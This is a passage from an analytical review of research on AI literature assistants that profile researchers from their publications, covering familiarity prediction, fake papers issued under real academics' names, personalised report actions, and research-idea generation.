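In *Personalized Jargon Identification for Enhanced Interdisciplinary Communication*, Guo, Chang and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether an assistant can tell what a researcher like Duarte already knows, which neither satisfaction nor similarity measures. They selected 100 abstracts from other fields that computer scientists often look up, and used a language model to extract 956 important terms. Eleven computer science researchers then gave 10,571 ratings of their familiarity with the terms, from 1 (never heard of it) to 5 (understand it deeply). A rating of 3 or more counted as familiar.

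The raters had published between one and 60 papers, with a median of ten. They all worked in computer science but varied a lot in what they knew. They all agreed on 19% of the terms and split about evenly on 15%. A system given only the fact that someone was a computer scientist would have been right about half the time on the evenly split terms.

To check the ratings, Guo and colleagues asked each rater to define ten of the terms without looking anything up. The definitions matched the ratings 81% of the time. In most of the mismatches, the rater had worked out a definition from the abstract. So the ratings were a reasonable guide to knowledge, but even a system that predicted them all correctly would sometimes have been wrong about what a person could explain.

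The study compared two ways of predicting familiarity: regression and GPT-4. Regression is a statistical method that weighs clues, such as how often a term appeared in the researcher's papers and how closely the abstract resembled them. One version was trained on the researcher's own ratings of other terms, and another on other people's ratings. GPT-4 was given the term and its abstract. In some runs it was also given basic facts about the researcher, the abstracts of some publications or a few sample ratings.

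GPT-4 did better than regression in every setting, although the regression models had far more ratings to learn from. Adding the researcher's publications helped more than adding sample ratings, and five publications worked better than ten. Papers did help a model predict what their author knew, which supports the idea behind inferred profiles. However, GPT-4 already predicted well from only the term and the abstract, probably because some terms are obscure to nearly everyone outside a field.

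It is also unclear how much the personal papers added beyond the researcher's subfield. Guo and colleagues' summary credits personal publications with the highest accuracy, but in their more detailed comparison, subfield information seemed to work best. If so, Duarte might get much of the benefit by typing "flood hydrologist" and leaving her papers out. When a researcher had too few publications, the team also added papers that the researcher had cited, so the personal data didn't always come only from the researcher's own work.

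Knowing which terms a reader finds unfamiliar isn't enough to decide what to explain, because raters sometimes wanted an example of a term they already knew. In a preliminary study, ten researchers compared original abstracts with versions that a language model had rewritten for them. Nine preferred the rewritten version of a medical abstract, but only five preferred it when the abstract came from linguistics or psychology, which were closer to their own work. The researchers liked the idea of links to their own research, but the model had usually made those links up.

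The models in this study are now several generations old, so its results are useful mainly as history. In interviews for MyScholarQA, which Chang later worked on, people judged whole profiles, so the interviews don't show whether newer models are better at predicting a person's vocabulary.

### Where the errors come from

Some errors come from the papers the model is given. If Duarte and a statistician wrote the same eight papers together, a system that read only those papers couldn't reliably give them different profiles, and would probably credit both with her knowledge of runoff and his knowledge of Bayesian statistics. Some journals print a statement of what each author did, which would help. The Columbia paper ends with one, but the team's pipeline would miss such statements because it collects only titles, abstracts and subject headings.

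Profiles can also underestimate what a researcher knows, because some knowledge never reaches a paper. Duarte may have learned about neural networks by teaching, reviewing papers, or running an experiment that failed. A longer publication list won't reveal this, and a more capable model can only guess at it. Some users of MyScholarQA suggested adding notes from their current projects and questions they had previously asked the assistant. These would fill some of the gaps, but they are much more private than published papers.

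Old interests are harder to assess. *Scalable Scientific Interest Profiling Using Large Language Models* includes a test of how often researchers change direction. The team sorted papers into 30 topics and gave each researcher a score:

diversity = number of different topics / number of publications

Eighty researchers scored below 0.3, which the team interpreted as stable interests, and only seven scored above 0.7. The team concluded that giving more weight to recent papers would rarely change a profile much. But the score falls as people publish more. With 30 topics, someone with 120 papers can't score above 0.25, even if they have worked on every topic. The score also ignores the order of the papers, so it can't distinguish a researcher who alternates between two topics from one who dropped the first ten years ago. The team also charted topics by year and says the chart shows that researchers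 tend to stay with the same topic. That is better evidence, but it doesn't show whether Duarte still uses the method from her thesis, because she could abandon the method without leaving her topic.

When a system confuses researchers who share a name, it adds whole papers to the wrong profile. The Columbia team acknowledges that adding an institution to the search is a simple remedy and that better methods exist, but it did not measure how many papers its pipeline assigned to the wrong person. Even a perfect method for separating people with the same name would depend on the names on the papers being genuine.

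### Papers their named authors never wrote

In November 2026, that assumption became harder to rely on. Times Higher Education's *‘AI slop’ papers published under prominent academics’ names* (2026) describes a group of little-known journals that published AI-generated papers under the names of professors who had not written them. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports in *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招* that one of those professors, Alan Said, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg, received a Google Scholar alert about a new paper on intelligent systems and sustainable development listed under his name. He works on AI and sustainability, so the title was plausible, but he had never seen the paper.

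When Said complained to the company that had registered the journal's web address, it told him the article was gone. But the journal had kept the paper and replaced his name with someone else's. Two days later the name changed again. Other false papers carried the names of well-known AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li. Jure Leskovec, a computer scientist at Stanford, learned of a paper in his name only when a reporter wrote to him.

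NBC News' *Academic journals publishing fake AI generated stories* (2026) reports that a network of fake journals published more than a hundred AI-generated papers within a few months. One of the papers appeared on the Google Scholar profile of Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, who heard about it from a colleague.

The most detailed evidence comes from *False authorship* (Spinellis, 2025), written by another victim. After a journal published an article under his name in December 2023, Spinellis downloaded all 220 articles from the journal's website. He examined the 53 with the fewest in-text citations, because a lack of citations seemed to be a sign of AI-generated work in that journal. At least 48 appeared to be mostly AI-generated. Some named professors at well-known universities as authors, including two who had died years before the articles came out. Others named authors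 who probably wanted a longer publication list. Because the 53 articles were not a random sample, they can't be used to estimate how much of the journal was fake, let alone how much of the scholarly record.

Spinellis found that the false article had his correct university and a valid DOI, a permanent identifier for articles. A program that checked only those details would have accepted it. Checking whether a paper's subject matches the researcher's field would catch some false papers. Christopher Manning, a Stanford researcher who works on language, found his name on one in a supposed journal of clinical medicine, according to 机器之心. But this check would probably have accepted the paper in Said's name, which matched his field.

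None of these reports describes an assistant that used a false paper in a profile, but an assistant that looks up Duarte on Google Scholar could easily take in a false paper along with her real ones. One more paper would probably make little difference if she had hundreds of publications, but with only eight, it could add a method she has never used to her profile, especially if the assistant followed MyScholarQA's rule that every paper must support at least one inference. Removing the paper from the index later would not correct a profile that the assistant had already saved.

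Researchers who pick their own papers are much safer, because they are unlikely to choose one they don't recognise. The risk is greater when a service collects the papers itself, and greatest for people who don't know it has profiled them. Said at least received an alert about the paper, but he might not receive one about a profile based on it.

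## Does a profile make literature reports more useful?

An accurate profile can still fail to improve a report. The most encouraging evidence that profiles help comes from five computer science students who tried an early version of MyScholarQA. They brought papers that interested them and two questions they had already asked a deep research agent. They later compared MyScholarQA's personalised reports by email with generic ones from ScholarQA, the system it extends, and all five preferred the personalised ones, according to Balepur and colleagues.

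Using the students' papers may not be the only reason the personalised reports did better. The students had chosen and edited the actions behind those reports, and highlighting showed where the system had followed their choices. They could therefore tell which report was which, and people tend to like things they helped to make. The finished version of MyScholarQA also runs several searches for each question, while ScholarQA runs one. If the early version did too, its reports may have drawn on better sources. A fairer test would have included a report that followed actions the students had picked from a generic list.

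Participants in the later interviews had no generic version to compare with, so their 73% satisfaction rate is weak evidence on whether personalisation improved the reports.

### LLM judges liked the personalised actions more than people did

Before the interviews, Balepur and colleagues gave an LLM judge the profiles of simulated users and asked it to choose between personalised and generic actions. It chose the personalised ones 91.3% to 94.7% of the time, depending on which model wrote them. The five students liked about 60% of each kind.

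The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the judge chose directly between the two kinds of action and the students did not. But the judge also had an easier task, because it had the profile and could look for actions that matched it. An action that compares neural networks with Ines Duarte's runoff models matches her profile very well, but she may still not want it. The judge's other scores had already pointed to a possible problem, as it found 89% to 94% of the generic actions compatible with the user's question, but only 72% to 84% of the personalised ones.

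Other developers report large gains from personalisation on similar evidence. *Personalized Deep Research* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a profile from a user's documents and uses it at every stage, from planning to writing. In one test, systems had to write a paper's abstract as its author would. An LLM judge scored how well the content suited the author's interests and goals, and gave Li and colleagues' system 7.82 out of 10 and OpenAI's Deep Research 5.40. On word overlap with the real abstract, the two were almost level (0.310 and 0.302), and Google's Gemini agent did better than both (0.349). The judge was DeepSeek R1, which also powers Li and colleagues' system, so it may have favoured its own kind of writing. The test also rewards text that resembles what the author wrote, whereas Duarte wants a report on something she doesn't yet know.

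*Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026) describes PDR-Bench, a benchmark that pairs each research task with several user profiles. It scores a report separately for its fit to the user, its general quality and its factual reliability. Developers can use the separate scores to notice when a report suits the user better but gets more facts wrong. The score for fit still needs checking against real users, because PDR-Bench also relies on synthetic data and LLM judges.

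### What users complained about

The interviews show more clearly where personalised reports go wrong. The table lists the most common complaints about actions and reports, with invented examples. Percentages are calculated separately for actions and reports, as shares of all complaints about each.

| Output | Complaint | Share | What it might look like for Duarte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Too narrow | 43.8% | "I can cover only small mountain catchments." |
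| Action | Strays from the question | 23.6% | "I can add a section on flood insurance." |
| Action | User doubts the system can do it | 13.5% | "I can test each method on your rainfall data." |
| Report | Too vague | 38.0% | The report says that some networks "handle uncertainty well". |
| Report | Wrong style or format | 25.3% | She wanted a table and got four paragraphs. |
| Report | Ignores part of an action | 22.8% | She asked for methods with error ranges, and half have none. |

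About two-thirds of the complaints about actions concerned scope. A profile could cause both kinds of scope error, by pulling a report towards the user's speciality or away from the question. However, users also saw generic actions, and the published percentages don't separate complaints about those from complaints about actions based on a profile. Only 5.6% of the complaints about actions came from experts who didn't want basic material such as definitions.

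Factual mistakes and bad citations made up 10.1% of the complaints about reports. That may be an undercount, since participants had about 15 minutes to read and rate their reports, too little time to check many sources.

The highlighting helped some users skim, but when an action had no highlighted text, some people assumed that no such research existed, even though the system might have made a mistake. If Duarte asked for neural networks tested on small catchments and saw no highlights, she might conclude that she had found a gap in the literature and plan a project around it.

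### Papers compared with past choices

The interviews could not show whether papers are a good source of personalisation, because the users had nothing to compare them with. Balepur and colleagues supplied that comparison in *DRACULA*, released in April 2026. Nineteen researchers took part, working about 450 hours in total over five weeks. The team had excluded a twentieth for reusing the same explanations.

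Each researcher chose 50 questions that interested them from those people had asked ScholarQA. For every question, a language model proposed eight actions, four based on the question alone and four that also drew on papers the researcher had picked. The researcher ticked the actions they wanted and explained their choices. MyScholarQA then wrote the report, and the researcher judged how well it had carried out each chosen action. This produced 8,103 decisions to accept or reject an action and 5,230 judgments of the results. The system was better at carrying out actions than at proposing ones the researchers wanted. The researchers chose actions based on the question alone more often than those that also drew on papers.

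In a follow-up, 18 of the researchers each wrote ten new questions. For each question, GPT-4.1 proposed four actions from each of four sources, for a total of 16 before duplicates were removed. Balepur and colleagues took each user's stated preferences from five rules the user had written, after weeks of using the system, to describe an ideal research agent. The revealed preferences were the user's earlier questions and the actions the user had accepted or rejected.

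| What GPT-4.1 had besides the question | Actions chosen | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The user's past choices (revealed preferences) | 85.7% | 83.0% to 88.4% |
| Nothing | 81.7% | 78.7% to 84.7% |
| The user's own rules (stated preferences) | 74.1% | 70.7% to 77.5% |
| The user's papers | 68.2% | 64.6% to 71.8% |

Papers did clearly worse than no personal information, by 13.5 percentage points, and the intervals are far apart. Stated preferences also did clearly worse than generic actions. Past choices did four points better than generic actions, but this lead is less certain because its margin of error is also about four points if the two figures are independent. Stated preferences did 5.9 points better than papers, which just exceeds the margin of about five points given by the same calculation.

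All these intervals are probably too narrow for conclusions about researchers in general. They are about as wide as they would be for 640 independent choices, but only 18 people made the choices, and someone who dislikes tables will reject many actions for that reason. However, the comparison is fairer because everyone chose among all four kinds of action for the same questions. The poor result for papers also agrees with the five-week study, in which four different models proposed the actions.

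Past choices had an advantage because, after 50 questions with eight actions each, a researcher had made about 400 decisions of exactly the kind GPT-4.1 had to predict. An assistant would not have this record for a new user. Actions based on a researcher's papers don't require it, but the researchers more often chose generic actions, which don't require it either.

As in the interviews, the researchers chose the papers and could include ones they hadn't written, so the result doesn't show how well a system would work with someone's complete publication list.

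The follow-up also doesn't show whether people benefited from the actions they chose, because they chose them before reading any report. Balepur and colleagues warn that a system built to offer what users select may reinforce what they already believe, or give them reports that seem helpful without improving their work. Duarte might always accept an offer to include error ranges and never learn about a good method that lacks them.

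### Predicting which actions a researcher will choose

Balepur and colleagues also tested how well a model could predict the choices from the five-week study. The model received a question and a proposed action, and had to say whether the user had chosen it. They scored the predictions with macro-F1, which uses the F1 formula given earlier for BERTScore but counts correct predictions instead of similar words. For chosen actions, precision is the share of actions predicted as chosen that the user really chose, and recall is the share of the user's chosen actions that the model predicted. The same calculation for rejected actions gives a second F1, and

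macro-F1 = (F1 for chosen actions + F1 for rejected actions) / 2

The average matters because the users chose 68% of the actions in the test. A model that always predicted "chosen" would be right 68% of the time, with an F1 of 0.81 for chosen actions and 0 for rejected ones. Its macro-F1 would be about 0.40, lower than the 0.497 from random guessing.

| What GPT-5 knew about the user | Macro-F1 |
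|---|---|
| The user's past choices | 0.683 |
| Rules that GPT-5 inferred from those choices | 0.631 |
| A mixture of all users' past choices | 0.614 |
| Rules that the user wrote | 0.603 |
| The user's past choices and papers | 0.582 |

Adding papers to a user's past choices lowered the score by 0.101. Each score has a standard error of about 0.02, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The score fell most for predictions about paper-based actions, where papers might have seemed most useful, dropping from 0.726 to 0.571. For generic actions, it dropped from 0.640 to 0.593.

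Adding the user's papers surprisingly made the predictions worse, perhaps because GPT-5 gave too much weight to any resemblance between the papers and an action. It may therefore have predicted "chosen" for actions that matched the person but not the question. The papers may also have made the prompt too long. Balepur and colleagues doubt that length was the main difficulty in the task, because cutting the history to 50 past choices didn't raise the score, but that experiment did not test the effect of adding several papers. They tested papers with only one model, and because they always included a history, the results do not show how well papers alone would predict a new user's choices.

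Even a perfect record of someone's past choices has limits. Five months after the first study, 18 researchers answered four of their questions again. Balepur and colleagues used the new choices to predict the old ones and got a macro-F1 of 0.672. GPT-5, using the researchers' past choices, scored 0.664 on the same questions. The researchers' new choices therefore predicted their old ones about as well as GPT-5 did.

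GPT-5 had not necessarily reached the limit for every researcher. One researcher's two sets of choices matched almost perfectly, at 0.945, while another's scored 0.434, worse than random guessing usually does. GPT-5 made many of its mistakes on researchers with stable preferences, which suggests that a better model could do better. The individual scores are rough, though, because each comes from only four questions.

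Some of the changes had good reasons. One researcher first chose an action that would explain AI hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as a mismatch between distributions. Five months later they rejected it because they were "interested in solutions, not new insights". Their papers could hardly have revealed this change, since it concerned what they wanted from one report.

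### Why papers can mislead

A person's field is a poor guide to what they want at a given moment. Duarte might ask about neural networks because she is reviewing a grant application, preparing a lecture or deciding whether to hire a machine-learning specialist. Each task calls for a different report, but her papers don't show which task she is doing.

The explanations in *DRACULA* contain many mismatches of this kind. Users most often rejected an action because it would narrow the report too much. They gave this reason nearly 400 times, and it was also the main complaint in the MyScholarQA interviews. Another researcher turned down a list of open problems because "My question doesn't have much to do with dynamical systems". The least popular type of action was connecting the question to another field, which users chose 48.6% of the time. Balepur and colleagues found that users rejected these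 actions when the model had relied too heavily on the users' own papers.

The most popular actions were summaries of key points (79.8%) and comparisons of methods or technologies (77.4%). These suit almost any reader, which helps to explain why generic actions were hard to beat. Few researchers mentioned personalisation when they explained their choices. They cited a fit with their background in about 120 of some 4,800 acceptances, and blamed their profile in 49 of about 2,400 rejections. These counts are approximate because a language model sorted the explanations. The rejection count may also be too low, because someone who called an action "too narrow" may not have known that their papers had caused the problem.

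The prompt may also have worsened the results by requiring every paper-based action to relate to the user's profile and explain the connection, even when the question had little to do with the papers. An assistant that could ignore an irrelevant profile might do better. However, the prompts for stated and revealed preferences shared most of these instructions, so the instructions cannot easily explain why papers did worse than both.

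Evidence from a wider range of fields shows that a publication record is useful but limited. *MUSES* (Pandey, Kwon and Yu, 2026) tested how well researchers' past papers predict the literature used in the next paper they lead. In each of the main test's cases, about 140,000 in total, a search method received only the researcher's earlier papers and ranked up to 2.33 million candidate works. The test counted works that the researcher cited for the first time in the next paper.

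One of the methods placed at least one newly cited work in its top 100 in 32.3% of cases, compared with 5.2% for a list of the most cited papers. Rankings based on the researcher's own record scored more than six times as high as those based on the records of people working on similar topics, so the record contained information about the individual as well as the subject. But on average, the method found only about 9% of the newly cited works.

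Pandey and colleagues then added the title of the next paper. The share of cases with at least one success rose by 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on how they decided which works counted. Adding the abstract raised it by another 10 to 12 points. A real assistant could not have the title or abstract, since neither existed when the project began, and a rough working title would probably help less. Still, a few words about the current project improved predictions considerably over past papers alone.

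Different baselines explain why past papers helped in *MUSES* but did harm in *DRACULA*. The baseline in *MUSES* was a list of popular papers chosen without any information about the topic. In *DRACULA*, the generic actions already took the user's question into account, and a question contains a lot of information about what someone wants. The gain from adding a title in *MUSES* supports this explanation. Pandey and colleagues compared past papers alone with past papers plus a title, so it remains unclear how much the papers add once the title is known.

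Software developers have described a similar preference for information about the current task. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), 20 participants disagreed on whether ChatGPT's memory of personal information helped their work. Some of those planning software found it unhelpful because they already knew what they wanted. The participants generally preferred a memory limited to the project over one about themselves. By the same reasoning, two sentences about her grant review might be more useful to Duarte's assistant than eight papers.

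### Can less popular actions still add variety?

Balepur and colleagues argue that personalised actions can be useful without being more popular than generic ones. They widen users' choice if they differ from the generic actions and users accept more than half of them. In the follow-up, only 12.1% of the actions in the generic list and the list based on past choices overlapped.

This is a reasonable defence of past choices but a weaker one of papers. The 12.1% does not cover paper-based actions, and more than half is a low standard when users accept most of what they see. The researchers chose an average of 2.7 out of every four paper-based actions and 3.3 out of every four generic ones. To show that papers add worthwhile variety, an experiment would have to compare four paper-based actions with four *additional* generic ones, since a model can also write a longer generic list.

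There is some indirect evidence in favour of papers. In the earlier tests with simulated users, an LLM judge checked whether ScholarQA's ordinary report already did what each action proposed. For actions by GPT-4.1, it found that 66.3% of the personalised ones would change the report, against 49.1% of the generic ones. Combining these figures with the follow-up gives a rough estimate of how many actions are both wanted and new:

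paper-based: 0.682 × 0.663 = 0.45

generic: 0.817 × 0.491 = 0.40

On this estimate, papers do slightly better. But the calculation combines figures from different users and questions, and it assumes that people are as likely to choose a new action as one the report would have followed anyway, when they may well prefer the familiar ones. The estimate shows that the argument from variety could be right, but the selection rates alone can't settle whether it is.

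Variety also has drawbacks. Duarte has to read the extra actions, and one that narrows the search may remove material she wants. This matters less if she can easily ignore the list, and more if an assistant applies the actions without asking her.

### Time saved, and researchers outside computer science

Several interviewees expected MyScholarQA to save them time. One thought it could save "on the order of days", because generic systems need so many corrections. These were guesses after a single session. Users also have to spend time checking the profile, which took about 45 minutes in the interviews, and choosing actions, which takes a few minutes each time. Balepur and colleagues recommend longer studies that record how long people take and which citations they open.

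Newer figures on time saved are also users' estimates. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on CoSLR, a system that helps people carry out systematic literature reviews. Of its users, 49.2% estimated that it saved them between 25% and 50% of the usual time, and 27.0% estimated more. They were comparing the whole system with traditional methods, so the figures don't measure what personalisation would add. Users also asked for better ways to trace the evidence and clearer points for checking the work by hand, and these checks would use up some of the time saved.

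Everyone who rated MyScholarQA's actions and reports was a computer scientist, and Balepur and colleagues say that the *DRACULA* results apply directly only to that group. Researchers in other fields may use literature tools differently. For example, a hydrologist who has studied the same catchments for twenty years may mostly ask questions closely related to her own papers, and the LLM judge found personalised actions more compatible with questions of that kind. *MUSES* covers many more fields, but Pandey and colleagues tested search methods. They did not test whether the results helped anyone, which they say only a user study can measure.

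## Does a profile help with writing and with choosing research ideas?

An assistant that writes a literature report can take most of its direction from the user's question. If Ines Duarte asks it to draft an abstract or suggest her next project, her request gives it less direction, so her papers might matter more. Most studies of writing test whether a model can reproduce published titles and abstracts. Fewer studies examine research ideas, but two asked researchers to rate ideas generated for them.

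### Titles from an author's earlier papers

Much of the work on personalised writing uses the *LaMP* benchmark (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023). Two of its seven tasks use academic papers. In one, the model writes a title for an abstract. In the other, it reads a paper's title and picks which of two other papers the author cited.

Each author's file contains the titles and abstracts of about 90 papers on average. Salemi and colleagues call this file a profile, though it is only the material from which a profile could be inferred. Before each task, a search program picks relevant papers from the file and adds them to the prompt. The table shows results for FlanT5-base, a small model that the team trained for each task. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the generated title shares with the published one.

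| What the model had besides the task | Titles (ROUGE-1) | Correct citations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.418 | 51.8% |
| A random paper from anyone's file | 0.408 | 53.9% |
| A random paper by the same author | 0.409 | 59.8% |
| The author's paper with the best-matching words | 0.440 | 64.9% |
| The author's papers, with the search tuned for the task | 0.450 | 73.4% |

When the model wrote titles, giving it a random paper by the author worked no better than giving it a random paper by anyone, and both worked slightly worse than giving it no paper. Only the author's papers close to the topic helped, so the model may have learned more about the subject than about how the author writes titles. We can't tell from these scores whether a stranger's paper on the same topic would have worked as well. The citation task is better evidence that papers contain information about the individual, because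 even a random paper by the author led to a score six percentage points higher than a random paper by anyone.

Later models have gained little from a few examples. In *MoF*'s (2026) comparison runs, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.422 on titles with no examples, 0.434 with one of the author's earlier papers and 0.433 with two. Researchers have also moved on to longer texts. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) uses LongLaMP, a successor benchmark in which the model writes an abstract from a title, keywords and the author's earlier publications, though *SpecSteer* (2026) still uses tasks from both benchmarks.

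### Strangers' profiles worked almost as well

*Step-back Profiling* tested written profiles, in which GPT-3.5-turbo condensed an author's history into keywords, topics, writing style and preferences. With these profiles, it scored 0.469 on LaMP's title-writing task, compared with 0.398 for ChatGPT with papers from the author's file. The papers worked better for predicting citations, with 70.1% correct compared with 62.4% for the profiles. A short profile probably leaves out details that help predict what someone will cite.

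The team then built a test for papers with several authors, using 500 software engineering papers. The model received a profile of each author and wrote research topics, research questions, an abstract or a title. The scores below are again ROUGE-1.

| Profiles in the prompt | Topics | Questions | Abstracts | Titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' own | 0.337 | 0.201 | 0.145 | 0.505 |
| The authors' own, in random order | 0.321 | 0.193 | 0.138 | 0.492 |
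| Randomly chosen people's | 0.328 | 0.195 | 0.142 | 0.498 |
| None | 0.297 | 0.180 | 0.128 | 0.475 |

Randomly chosen people's profiles produced 71% to 82% of the gain, depending on the task. Those people probably came from the same collection, in which case their profiles would still have shown the model what software engineers write about and how. *Step-back Profiling* takes the remaining gap as evidence that the profiles captured individual style and expertise. But on all four tasks, the right profiles in the wrong order did worse than randomly chosen people's profiles. That is hard to explain if the model was mainly using the profiles' information about each author, and it suggests that some of these small differences are noise.

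### Why resemblance is a weak test of help

Suppose Duarte published a paper called "Error ranges for flood forecasts in small catchments". The title "Flood forecasts for small catchments without error ranges" would score 0.88 because it shares seven of its eight words with hers, but it describes the opposite kind of paper. "How uncertain are predictions of inundation in headwater basins?" would suit her paper quite well but score only 0.12, because the two titles share only the word "in".

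BERTScore would treat the second title more fairly. But as *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) points out, such measures can't capture a particular user's preferences or allow for several valid answers. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) uses GPT-5 to judge how closely generated abstracts match the originals in content, structure and style. This comparison is more flexible, but it still judges each abstract against the original.

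There are several reasons to doubt that standard. A co-author or editor may have chosen the title, and Duarte may never have liked it. She may want to write more clearly than she did five years ago, or for a town council instead of hydrologists. A model that copied her old habits would score well but help her little, and other people could use it to imitate her.

The model may also have seen the paper's title in training. Salemi and colleagues note that models are unlikely to have trained on the private emails used in another of their tasks. Published papers, however, could be in the training data, and a model that has memorized a title can reproduce it without learning anything about its author.

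Asking authors what they think of a draft gives more useful evidence. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors who didn't know where an abstract came from thought AI-written ones were closer to ready for submission and intended to change them less. Authors also rated the AI-written abstracts as more readable on average (73.0 against 67.9). A comparison with Duarte's old abstracts would measure neither readiness nor readability. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) asks people whether they feel they own an AI draft after editing it to match their own voice, which word overlap can't measure either.

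An assistant can also help without writing any of the text. *PaperMentor* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that comments on drafts in Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers. The system draws on established researchers' writing advice instead of a profile of the user. In a study, 14 users rated 90.6% of the comments actionable and 67.5% valid. Validity matters more, since a user can act on bad advice. The study did not test personalisation, but a similar study could add Duarte's profile and check whether she found more of the comments valid.

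### Asking researchers to rate ideas

Literature assistants have also started to offer research ideas. Balepur and colleagues tell MyScholarQA to heavily prioritize extra sections that help with the user's research, such as follow-up ideas. This instruction doesn't show whether the user's papers improve those ideas.

In *Personalising Idea Recommendation by Scientific Assistants*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Elaref (2025) tested this directly with eight postdoctoral researchers. GPT-4o took a topic from each researcher's web page and generated ideas on it separately from three sets of papers: results of a general literature search, the researcher's own papers, and half of each. The model ranked the ideas, and each researcher rated the top two from each set from 1 to 10, for a total of 16 ideas per set. The researchers were the only judges.

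| Average rating | General literature | Own papers | Half of each | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.69 | 5.88 | 5.12 | 0.65 |
| Feasibility | 5.38 | 6.12 | 5.31 | 0.62 |
| Interest | 5.38 | 6.06 | 4.81 | 0.29 |
| Impact | 6.00 | 6.31 | 5.44 | 0.52 |
| Clarity | 4.31 | 4.44 | 4.75 | 0.89 |
| Worth pursuing | 5.19 | 5.44 | 4.38 | 0.47 |

Ideas from the researchers' own papers scored highest on average on every measure except clarity, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Elaref reports that feasibility improved, but individual ratings varied so much that the difference of 0.74 could easily be chance. The mixed set came last on five of the six measures, which is odd if a researcher's own papers help. Elaref suggests that combining the two sources may need a better method.

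The experiment could have missed a real benefit because it was small and its statistical test did not account for the same eight people rating all three kinds of idea. The general ideas were also partly personalised, because they addressed the researcher's own topic. On the other hand, the personal papers were hand-picked to be recent and relevant, with the researcher as first or second author, an advantage that an automatic look-up would lack.

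A far larger study found that most personalised ideas did not interest experienced researchers much. Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, recruited 110 research group leaders from Germany's Max Planck Society, nearly all natural scientists. GPT-4 proposed projects that combined each leader's work with an unnamed colleague's, and the leaders gave 4,451 ratings of how interesting they found the proposals. The average was 2.40 out of 5, and the most common rating was 1. About a quarter of the proposals received a 4 or 5.

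Gu and Krenn compared a simple profile with a more elaborate one. In the simple version, GPT-4 received only the titles of the two researchers' recent papers. In two other versions, it also received a pair of concepts, one from each researcher's work, chosen using a network built from 58 million papers. Proposals averaged 2.41 with titles alone, 2.45 with random pairs of concepts, and 2.35 with pairs that a model predicted would attract many citations, so the extra information brought no clear improvement. Because every version used the researchers' papers, the study doesn't show whether personalised ideas were more interesting than generic ones.

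A newer model made no clear difference either. Six of the group leaders rated ideas from GPT-4, GPT-5.2 and experienced PhD students without knowing the source. The average ratings were 2.50, 2.58 and 2.47 respectively, too close to show a clear difference. The students had ten minutes per idea and no internet access, so they might have done better under normal conditions.

Filtering proposals may be more promising than building a more detailed profile. Gu and Krenn trained a small neural network on some of the ratings and used it to rank other proposals. About 49% of its top five had received a 4 or 5, compared with about a quarter of all proposals. GPT-4o, given paper titles but no ratings, reached 46%. The ranking mixed proposals for different people, so it may partly have favored proposals that went to generous raters. Gu and Krenn have not yet tested whether it would improve newly generated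 ideas.

### A better fit, or more of the same work?

Ni and colleagues argue that an idea's novelty and feasibility depend on who pursues it. If they are right, a profile should help an assistant choose better ideas. A neural network that produces error ranges may be routine to a machine-learning specialist, but applying one to mountain floods would be new for Duarte. She also has the rainfall data to test it, which the specialist probably lacks.

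Papers reveal only some of what makes a project feasible. They may show that Duarte has rainfall data, but not whether she has the money or staff for another project. In *NanoResearch*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build the profile by asking the user questions, and use it in everything from choosing an idea to writing the paper. They report better results than other systems in tests with both simulated and human researchers. But the systems also differ in how they store experience and learn from feedback, so the comparisons don't show how much of the improvement came from the profile.

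The opposing worry is that a profile will keep researchers on familiar ideas. In the Delft experiment, one participant explained their rating of whether an idea was worth pursuing by saying "I had this idea before." Elaref counts this as praise, and it does suggest that the idea suited the researcher, but people gain little from hearing an idea they have already had.

Learning from researchers' ratings could make this narrowing worse. The group leaders in Gu and Krenn's study tended to rate projects lower when the colleague's field was further from their own (a modest correlation of −0.22). The design can't show whether they disliked interdisciplinary projects or preferred projects close to their own work. Either way, a system that learned from such ratings would probably offer Duarte more projects about floods. Gu and Krenn paired each leader with a colleague partly to avoid such narrowing.

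Not every distant suggestion is valuable, though, and users in *DRACULA* often rejected links to other fields. Originality and feasibility may also conflict more generally. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compared several ways of generating research ideas with two recent models and found that no method led on both. With GPT-5.4, the method that ranked first on either measure ranked last on the other. The study did not test profiles, but its results suggest that a profile that favours what Duarte can already do may make her ideas somewhat less original.

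### When many researchers get the same idea

A suggestion can suit Duarte and still be poor if the assistant also gives it to every other hydrologist. Ni and colleagues call the extreme case a "one-size-fits-all failure mode", in which different researchers who state the same goal receive essentially the same research. They present personalisation as the remedy.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, first ran a pilot study to check whether AI suggests similar ideas to different researchers. A small model, Claude Haiku, suggested one idea to each of 24 AI researchers based on their biographies and paper titles. Four of the 24 received an idea that nearly duplicated someone else's. Both pairs of duplicates were about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis, so the overlap was limited.

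They then built a system called DivAlign and tested it on 95 AI researchers in five subfields, using between three and fifteen papers from each. The model writes a profile with three main parts: how the person's research has developed, which datasets or software they have built, and which gaps their papers identify. It suggests five ideas and scores each one from 0 to 1 on three qualities:

fit = (executability + comprehensibility + growth potential) / 3

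Executability is whether the researcher could carry out the idea, and comprehensibility is whether they could assess the relevant literature critically. Growth potential is highest when they already have about 50% to 70% of the skills the idea requires. For Duarte, another physical model of runoff would score low on growth because she could already build it. A particle physics project would also score low, because she couldn't carry it out. A neural network for floods might score well.

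DivAlign chooses one idea per researcher, and subtracts a penalty if an idea resembles one it has already chosen for somebody else:

selection score = fit − 0.2 × similarity to the closest idea already chosen

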